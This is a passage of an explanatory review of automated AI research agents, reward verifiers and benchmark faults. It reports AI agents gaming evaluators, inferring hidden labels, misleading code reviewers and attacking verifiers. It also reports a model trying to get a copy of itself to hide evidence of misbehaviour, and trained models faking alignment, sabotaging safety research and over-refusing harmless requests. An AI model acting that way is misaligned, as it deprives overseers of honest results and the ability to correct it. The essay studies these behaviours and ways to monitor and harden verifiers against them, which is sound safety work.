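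The reward explains much of this. The starting program reaches a loss of 3.255, which earns a reward of 0.307. The best idea from the earlier search reached 3.141, which earns 0.318. A safe idea that changes almost nothing earns 0.307 every time, while an idea as good as the search's best earns less than that on average if it crashes more than 3.5% of the time.

The average seems to have risen mainly because fewer ideas crashed. If every working idea had only matched the starting program, the rise from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean that the share of working ideas grew from 63% to 80%. Si and colleagues also found that ideas were less likely to run when the model had reasoned longer, and that its reasoning became shorter during training. They suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas, which are harder to implement.

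A researcher usually needs one excellent idea and can discard the rest, so raising the average quality of ideas is of limited use. Suppose one idea in 100 would set a record. A batch of 128 ideas then has a 72% chance of containing at least one. If training makes such ideas ten times rarer, the chance falls to 12%, even if the typical idea has improved.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies, and none brought a clear gain. Showing the model earlier ideas and their results made no visible difference. A bonus for length kept the reasoning long, but the total reward stopped rising. A penalty for repeating earlier ideas kept the ideas varied, and their scores rose about as fast as before. The team stopped these runs early, so the runs are only weak evidence that such remedies fail.

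Researchers could try to fix either the implementer or the training objective. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), which tests whether language models can pick a good next step for a project, includes a case that closely matches this experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the objective, while the open model GPT-OSS 120B chose to build a better implementer, which the test counts as correct. A better implementer would reduce the penalty for complex ideas. But even if every idea ran, training on the average would favour an idea that always scores 0.310 over one that scores 0.318 a tenth of the time and 0.300 otherwise. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about maximising expected reward in general. It describes an alternative, FlowRL, which trains a model to spread its outputs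 in proportion to their rewards instead of concentrating on those with the highest reward.

### Does RLVR add new abilities?

The loss of variety is part of a wider dispute about what RLVR does. Some researchers think RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, while others think it mostly makes the model more likely to produce answers it could already find.

The usual test compares pass@k before and after training for a large k. If the original model catches up when both models get hundreds of attempts, training has mainly made solutions the original model could already find more likely. The table shows how this can happen with two invented problems, A and B.

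| Model | Chance of solving A in one attempt | Chance of solving B in one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 82% |
| After training | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

A trained model can do far better than the original with one attempt but solve fewer problems with 256 attempts, because training removed some of its rare solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025. In their results, standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often improved pass@1, the success rate with one attempt, without extending the range of problems a model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed that range.

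The test can overstate the original model's ability when the verifier checks only a final answer. In some competitions, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Some of the correct answers found over many attempts may therefore involve no sound reasoning.

The curriculum paper, from June 2026, accepts the finding about standard RLVR but disputes that it is a fixed limit. It argues that a curriculum, meaning training on problems in a planned order, can let a model solve some problems on which every attempt had failed. AlphaProof trains on easier variants of a hard problem for a similar reason.

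*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) describes the question as still open. It compares several explanations by intervening on a base model as it works on hard competition problems, and its subtitle attributes the benefit of training to "a few decisions the base model would not make". On that account, the base model can carry out most of a solution but makes the wrong choice at a few important points. This doesn't fit neatly with either side of the dispute, because changing a few choices adds little knowledge but could still determine whether the model solves a problem. The study covers only one trained model and its base model.

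The distinction matters less for research ideas than for mathematics problems, because each attempt takes so much computation. Testing 256 pre-training ideas in Si and colleagues' system would take about 850 processor-hours. A training method that made a one-in-a-hundred idea likely on the first attempt would therefore be useful even if the original model could already have produced that idea. Si and colleagues' training run did not achieve this either.

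### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on an alignment problem for Anthropic in April 2026. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with judgements that are sometimes wrong. Researchers study a smaller version of this problem, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from the labels. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The models' main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

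Their measure is *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

Suppose a weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and a strong model would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model trains on the teacher's labels instead and reaches 65%, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

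Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. One of their unusual methods trained only on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's internal representations of them, and reached 0.75.

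The 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method works. The agents could send any number of predictions to the evaluator and get a PGR back each time, so they were choosing methods by their scores on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a validation set.

Better evidence comes from testing two of the methods on data that the agents had not used to develop them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, where it scored about twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

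Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production". That overstates the evidence a little, because the agents' best method seems not to have been tested in production. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the most effective one, but the technical report gives its PGR as 0.78, and another method reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the large model's first guesses was too simple, and they say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

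### How much direction the agents needed

Each of the nine agents had started with a different, vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. In a second run without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on a few similar approaches. They still reached almost three times the human baseline, but did much worse than the first team. *Beneath the Diff* (September 2026), a study of agents that repeatedly edit and test research code, also examines this kind of convergence. It points out that the usual explanation, that a model is learning from its own output or judgements, doesn't directly apply when the feedback comes from running code.

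More detailed instructions hurt agents' performance in trials during development. Agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none because it led them to run full experiments before testing the assumption behind an idea. They also did badly with a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of these ideas sounded principled but didn't work, like those that expert reviewers had overrated before anyone ran them.

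The development trials also suggest that an agent learns more from the full execution feedback than from the score. If an idea fails because training updates became too large, an agent that reads the logs can lower the learning rate and try again, while a search guided only by scores may drop the whole approach. Wen and colleagues did not confirm these observations at full scale.

### Shortcuts in the weak-to-strong study

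Several agents found ways to score well without learning from the weak teacher. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On code, some agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, and others identified which language model had written each program and how reliable that model was. Agents also tried many random starts and kept the one that scored best, and used changes in their scores to infer the correct labels for a few uncertain examples.

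None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Some shortcuts on mathematics and code also passed the tests on harder problems from the same field, because the data for those problems contained the same pattern.

Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using shortcuts, and it used the chat data for the main experiment because that data was harder to exploit, so the shortcuts are not a reason to dismiss the 0.97 result altogether. But they show that a held-out test offers little protection against shortcuts when an agent can query it freely or when it shares the original data's flaws.

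### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) closed some of these loopholes. It covers ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results, then trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour.

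The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test examples, so they couldn't recover labels as the earlier agents had. Another AI model read the code before each run and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a more capable model.

A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then combined these shares with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers). A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the combined score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easy ones.

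According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On a benchmark withheld from the agents, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool that uses one language model to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and another to score the result. The methods they selected did better than the untrained model in almost every audit, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri and some of the benchmarks use a language model as a judge, so not all of these scores come from verifiers in the strict sense.

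Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, although Anthropic's summary says the methods improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". For five failures, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The methods for these failures still passed the capability check because it used only 200 prompts for this test and could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capabilities but doesn't establish that they are unchanged.

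### Why one benchmark was not enough

Chen and colleagues repeated part of the study with only one benchmark as the target. A team given a prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the team's method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 11.9%.

The same happened with jailbreaks. Three teams each optimised a different benchmark and made progress on it. On the benchmarks a team had not seen, its best method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many high-scoring methods only taught the model to refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and a separate check rejected those methods. This is direct evidence for the critics' concern that optimisation improves what a verifier covers and leaves the rest unchanged.

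Using several benchmarks together worked much better, but further gains on them still seemed to bring diminishing returns. For two failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different positions on the leaderboard and audited them with Petri, which no agent had optimised for in these runs. Lower Petri scores indicate safer behaviour.

| Method's position on the leaderboard | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
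|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement in audit scores came in the lower half of the leaderboard. From the middle to the top, benchmark scores kept rising but audit scores barely moved. With four methods per failure, the data can't show whether the gains stop or only slow down. There is no sign that audit scores fell sharply near the top, which would have suggested that the best methods were exploiting the benchmarks.

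### The human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The score is also a geometric mean, so a first attempt that fails to improve even one benchmark gets zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

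On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal. The headline figures show a much larger lead, with the agents closing 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the researchers' figure is the average of the human proposals.

In a better-matched experiment, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Even when five agents started from five different human ideas, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts and the result was no better. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, separate starting points helped a great deal. One possible reason for the difference is that good methods for these failures have already been published, and the agents converge on them. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used variations of one technique.

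### Cheating in the ten-failure study

After the runs, an AI monitor read the agents' complete records and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). Chen and colleagues excluded those 39. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its code. (Some cases fell into more than one group.) Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

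The low rate is encouraging, but it includes only the cases the monitor recognised. The agents often stated their intentions in their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined system could hide its intentions.

### New data, larger models and a fair comparison

The three studies differ in how far they tested their results.

| Study | New data | Larger models | Human comparison |
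|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Tied with the best student; far behind the speedrun record |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Best method worked on mathematics and partly on code; another failed on code | One method showed no clear gain in production | Two people for seven days, compared with 800 agent-hours |
| Ten alignment failures | Better than the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks | Gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger | 28 people who could not revise their ideas |

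The ten-failure study has the strongest evidence on new data and larger models, probably because its agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. But a model 4.7 times the size of a small one is still far from a production system. In a test closer to production, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimised the Petri score, and the comparison also used Petri, so the result lacks an independent test. The released model's training also had to cover much more than these ten failures.

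None of the studies includes a fully fair human comparison. The Stanford course comes closest, since the students and agents had the same task and training time, and they tied. In the weak-to-strong study, two people working twelve hours a day would have put in 168 hours, about a fifth of the agents' total. A fair test would give people and agents the same evaluator, computing budget and number of scored attempts, and compare their final methods on data neither had used. Agents could still turn out to be the better choice in practice, because they cost far less. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a researcher.

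*Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) uses stricter rules for the final test. Its agents start with a published paper and a working reproduction of its results, then have twelve hours on eight processors to improve on those results. The test data isn't in the agents' environment, and the people running the study compute the final score themselves after the agents finish. An agent therefore has to choose its method using training or validation data, rather than the repeated test scores that the weak-to-strong agents used.

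None of the three main studies gave a second group of agents human ratings in place of experimental results. In the closest comparison, GPT-5's search beat the same number of ideas produced without feedback, which shows that measured results were better than no feedback.

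## How often verifiers accept bad work, and how they are repaired

An agent that learns from measured scores also learns from the errors in them. Some of these errors come from ordinary faults in tests that no AI system has tried to exploit. Researchers can count these errors by having people review the work that the tests scored.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published such a comparison for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for faulty tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. They reviewed the patches as they would any contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

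To account for inconsistent reviewing, METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets a corrected score of 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' merge rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores with the correction and 35 points below without it.

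The correction is uncertain too. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the corrected score in that example anywhere from 62% down to 42%. The published error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and lower the models' corrected scores.

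For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason: the patch did not resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are false acceptances by the tests, while the third is something the tests were not designed to measure. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not resolve the issue. GPT-5 had more quality problems than Anthropic's models. Minor faults don't explain the whole gap, because scores still fell by roughly half when METR accepted any patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

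METR cautions that the agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what the agents can do. These caveats matter less for judging the tests, because a reward or leaderboard score depends on whether the patch passes, and about half of the passing patches were not ready to merge.

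### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI looked for the opposite error in SWE-bench Verified, namely tests that reject correct patches. Three experts had reviewed each task before it entered the benchmark, but faults remained. The audit in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* covered 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks were faulty. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific function names that the description never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for unrelated features.

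The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks sampled. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because o3 usually solved them. Auditing tasks that a model fails is also a poor way to find false acceptances, because models tend to pass tasks with lax tests.

The maintainers in METR's study found far fewer false rejections. They reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and would have merged a patch for only one of them (3.7%). With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two studies also used different standards, since a maintainer may refuse a patch that works correctly.

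The audit found that several frontier models could reproduce the original fixes from memory. A model that can reproduce the original fix can also supply the function name that the description left out, so faulty tests of this kind favour models that were trained on the fix.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation because of what it found in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter examined all 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. Two separate reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so their counts exclude any faulty tasks that the filter missed. AI agents that could run the tests, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks faulty (27.4% of the benchmark).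 Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 faulty (34.1%).

Three of the four types of fault mainly cause false rejections: tests that demand a particular implementation, descriptions that omit a requirement the tests enforce, and descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth, tests that cover too little of the requested feature, causes false acceptances. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the AI reviewers did so in only 4.1%. The AI reviewers therefore seem to have been worst at noticing the fault that lets bad work through.

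The engineers' figures leave only 65.9% of the benchmark without a known fault, so if a model has a pass rate of 80.3%, at least 14 points of its score must come from tasks they judged broken. On those tasks, the model may have guessed the missing requirements, remembered the original code, or submitted incomplete work that the tests didn't catch.

### Training on faulty tests

These faults could do more damage once training rewards whatever passes, but Zhang's July 2026 comparison of two test suites found almost no loss on held-out tasks. Zhang had preregistered the analysis, with a loss of less than 1.5 points defined as acceptable. The result was well within that limit, and the results for two other small models from different families were also within it.

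Zhang also tested a way to find weak tests before training. The untrained model attempted each task 16 times, and a program counted the attempts that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Tasks with high counts were largely the ones that later rewarded wrong programs. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match, and adjusting for task difficulty hardly changed it. This check requires a better set of tests, which a developer could use for training instead, so it is most useful when those tests are too slow to run at every training step.

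In most experiments, researchers can't compute the true quality of every attempt, so they infer it from another test. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute it exactly. In this task, access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A model with 4 billion parameters has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can work out which features caused each decision.

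The true score is mainly the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (the share of the features that mattered that the model cited):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose three features caused a decision. An explanation that cites only two of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 score of 0.80. One that cites all three and five irrelevant features has a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision would still score the second explanation higher.

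Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model with this verifier and with others that each had a different flaw. The true score before this training was 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | What it misses | Score it reported at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Are the cited features enough? | Irrelevant features | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | Irrelevant features | 0.974 | 0.692 |
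| Is the decision right? | All the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

With the second and third verifiers, the model learned to pad its explanations, citing about eight features on average in the runs with the second. The verifier that checked only the decision did harm because it soon gave every attempt full marks, which left 137 of the 150 training steps with no differences in reward to learn from. Random errors weakened the improvement, while a language model that judged the explanations did no clear harm.

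Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The rate was 50% for the verifier that checked only the decision and 21% for the one that checked whether the features were enough. The second verifier did more damage despite its lower error rate because it overrated a habit the model could easily adopt. Its effect was harmful in all ten replication runs, and clearly so in seven, but the size of the harm varied too much to predict.

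The contrast with Zhang's result supports the idea that general exploits are the main danger, since padding works on every decision. But both experiments used small models and short tasks.

### Finding cheating in research transcripts

When an agent works for hours, its final score may not show how the agent achieved it. Finding out requires reading the record of the agent's commands, and these records are so long that developers often have another language model read them.

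*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. Each transcript contains at least one command that raises the score without doing the intended work, for example by fabricating results, using test data in training or leaving out unfavourable runs. The monitor has to name the exact commands. The median transcript has 264 commands and over a million characters, but only one offending command.

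Agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, so only 41 transcripts contain natural cases of cheating. For each of the other 128, a language model inserted cheating into an honest transcript and changed the later output to match. Two other models then checked the result, and people settled the models' disagreements.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
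| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the offending commands in the average transcript. Identifying the exact command is harder than detecting that something is wrong, so these figures may understate how often a monitor would raise an alarm. But Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates for the natural cases, so that part of the benchmark leaves out cheating that this model can't detect.

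Every HackBench transcript contains cheating, so the benchmark can't show how often a monitor would flag an honest run. That rate matters a lot when cheating is rare. Suppose 2.4% of runs involve cheating, which is the monitor's figure in the ten-failure study, and a monitor catches all of them but also flags 5% of honest runs. In 1,000 runs, it would flag 24 runs with cheating and 49 honest ones, and people would have to tell them apart.

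### Three results from one evaluation

Cheating can leave an evaluation without a usable result, as happened when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

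| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, the usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

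METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but because the model had cheated so often, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published account, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Hiding the tests and isolating the scorer

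Hiding the tests is the simplest way to stop an agent from writing its work around them, but agents can often guess what a verifier looks for. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to pass 1,860 computer tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), even though they could not see the verifiers' code. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports the same number of successful attacks but counts 323 vulnerable tasks out of 1,968 (16%). The share therefore depends on how one counts overlapping tasks.

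Isolating the verifier is a stronger protection. If the verifier runs in the environment where the agent works, the agent may be able to alter it or the software it relies on. Zeng and colleagues run the verifier in a separate sandbox and copy in only the task's expected output files. To decide which files to copy, they run a known solution and record which files it changes.

On 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, isolation cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks from 69.9% to 30.1%. When the attacker had a list of publicly known exploits, isolation cut the rate from 95.4% to 18.3%. But when the attacker could read the verifier's code, it still succeeded 96.1% of the time despite isolation. Isolation stops an agent from changing the verifier, but the agent can still submit files that exploit a gap in what the verifier checks.

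### Attack-and-fix loops

To close such gaps, Zeng and colleagues let AI agents attack and repair a verifier in turn. An attacker that can read the code looks for a way to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second agent proposes a repair. The repair takes effect only if a reviewer confirms that it hasn't weakened or changed the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a new agent can solve the task without hints. The attacker then attacks the repaired version. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds.

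GPT-5.6-Luna attacked and repaired the Terminal Bench verifiers, and stronger models then tested the repaired versions. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt.

| Type of attempt | Original | Scorer isolated | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
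| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The effect on a real evaluation depends on how often agents try to cheat. If they try in one run in ten, then by the acceptance formula, cheating would account for 7.7% of the passing runs with the original verifiers and 1.5% after the loop. If agents could also read the verifier's code, the share would fall only from 10.6% to 7.1%.

The loop also helped on other benchmarks. On 155 tasks from a collection called SETA, the success rate of Opus 5's unaided attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, it fell from 93.1% to zero. However, attacks aided by the verifier's code still succeeded 81.1% of the time on KernelBench.

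Each round brought less improvement. On Terminal Bench, the success rate of attacks made with access to the verifier's code fell by almost ten points per round in the first two rounds but by less than one point per round in the last five, and it was still falling at the end. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 attacks before making a single repair. With the same checks on honest solutions, this left the success rate at 83.3%, so attacking the repaired version again clearly helps.

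### The cost in false rejections

Repairs that stop a verifier from accepting cheating can also make it reject honest work. Zhong and colleagues' repair loop for KernelBench used a single reference solution to check that honest work still passed. By the eighth round, every attack failed, but so did every honest solution by the two models that tested the verifier, because the repairs had blocked a standard programming method that the reference solution did not use. After a model relaxed two of the defences, at least 92% of honest solutions passed and the attacks still failed.

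On Terminal Bench, the same paper used an AI agent to check each repair by solving the task. The success rate of unaided attacks by a stronger model fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. On one task, the repaired tests compared a program's calculations with a reference and rejected solutions that reached a valid result by another method.

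The later loop by Zeng and colleagues lowered the pass rate for honest work by only about two percentage points for Opus 5, probably because it replays many known solutions and also asks for a new one. When they removed all three checks, the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 91.2% to 71.2%, while the success rate of attacks with the verifier's code fell only from 63.1% to 57.5%.

This kind of repair is impossible for some tasks. Zhong and colleagues describe one that asks an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no test of the final state can show whether the agent overwrote the file first.

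The repairs held up fairly well against stronger models that couldn't see the verifier's code, as is usual in training and evaluation. But those models had only three attempts per task and did not learn from their successes, whereas an agent in training may make thousands of attempts and learn from any exploit that works. Zeng and colleagues leave the use of repaired verifiers in training to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the repairs would hold up there.

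### Planted shortcuts

Developers can also plant a shortcut and record which models take it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with text games such as Wordle. The model has access to a small file system that contains, for example, a hidden file with the solution. A program reports when the model opens the file, so nobody has to interpret a transcript.

Twelve models playing 21 games used a planted shortcut in 17.2% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments with five models, most cheated more when the game was harder. An explicit ban on cheating reduced the rate for all five but did not bring it to zero. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had cheated once almost always did so again.

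Planting shortcuts makes it easy to measure whether an instruction or a new training method reduces cheating. But it only detects the use of shortcuts that developers planted, and how often a model takes one kind of shortcut doesn't reliably predict how often it takes another. GPT-5.4-mini never opened the hidden solution file but exploited a planted programming error in 40% of runs. A capable model might also recognise a planted file as a test and behave better than usual.

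### Whether learned cheating spreads

A model that learns to exploit its tests could become more willing to act against people's wishes elsewhere, or it may only pick up a bad programming habit. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with flattery. Some of the models later altered the code that computed their own reward, though only rarely, and without having been trained to do it. In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on written examples of harmless cheating, and the models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

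Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to real training conditions in 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat at programming, then trained it on exploitable tasks from Anthropic's own training. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to pretend to share its trainers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. The information made cheating more likely, so the experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour but gives little evidence of how often it does.

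Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved the model's behaviour in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks. More varied safety training worked better. Another remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere, which suggests that the spread of misbehaviour depends on whether the model treats cheating as forbidden.

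This may be why ordinary test faults are less harmful. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, and Zhang points out that they involve no cheating, unlike the behaviour in MacDiarmid's work. However, the experiment did not test for wider misbehaviour. Zhang also cites a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues in which a model trained with an accurate reward cheated only 3% of the time but kept the ability to cheat. So a low rate of cheating after a verifier has been repaired doesn't show that the model has unlearned how to cheat.

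In some incidents that OpenAI shared, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. These incidents don't show that learning to cheat caused this behaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so open, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also have caught something worse. METR gives some of the credit to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would have given the model a reason to conceal its intentions there. METR would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, because training might have taught it to avoid detection, and outside evaluators could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

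## What can be used where no verifier exists

No program can decide whether a research plan is sound or whether a result supports its author's interpretation. To train or guide a generator on such work, developers use substitutes for a verifier, each of which leaves out part of what a good judge would notice.

### A rubric for a research plan

A *rubric* is a list of requirements that a good answer should meet. A language model, called the grader, reads the answer and decides which requirements it meets. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. One language model read about 6,900 published machine-learning papers and extracted a research goal and 15 requirements from each. Another model cut each list to ten.

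One of the goals was to design a system that improves the documentation of software tools, so that language models can use the tools better. This is its rubric in shortened form:

| Stated in the research goal | Not stated in the goal |
|---|---|
| Works without manual effort | Learns about the tools by trial and error |
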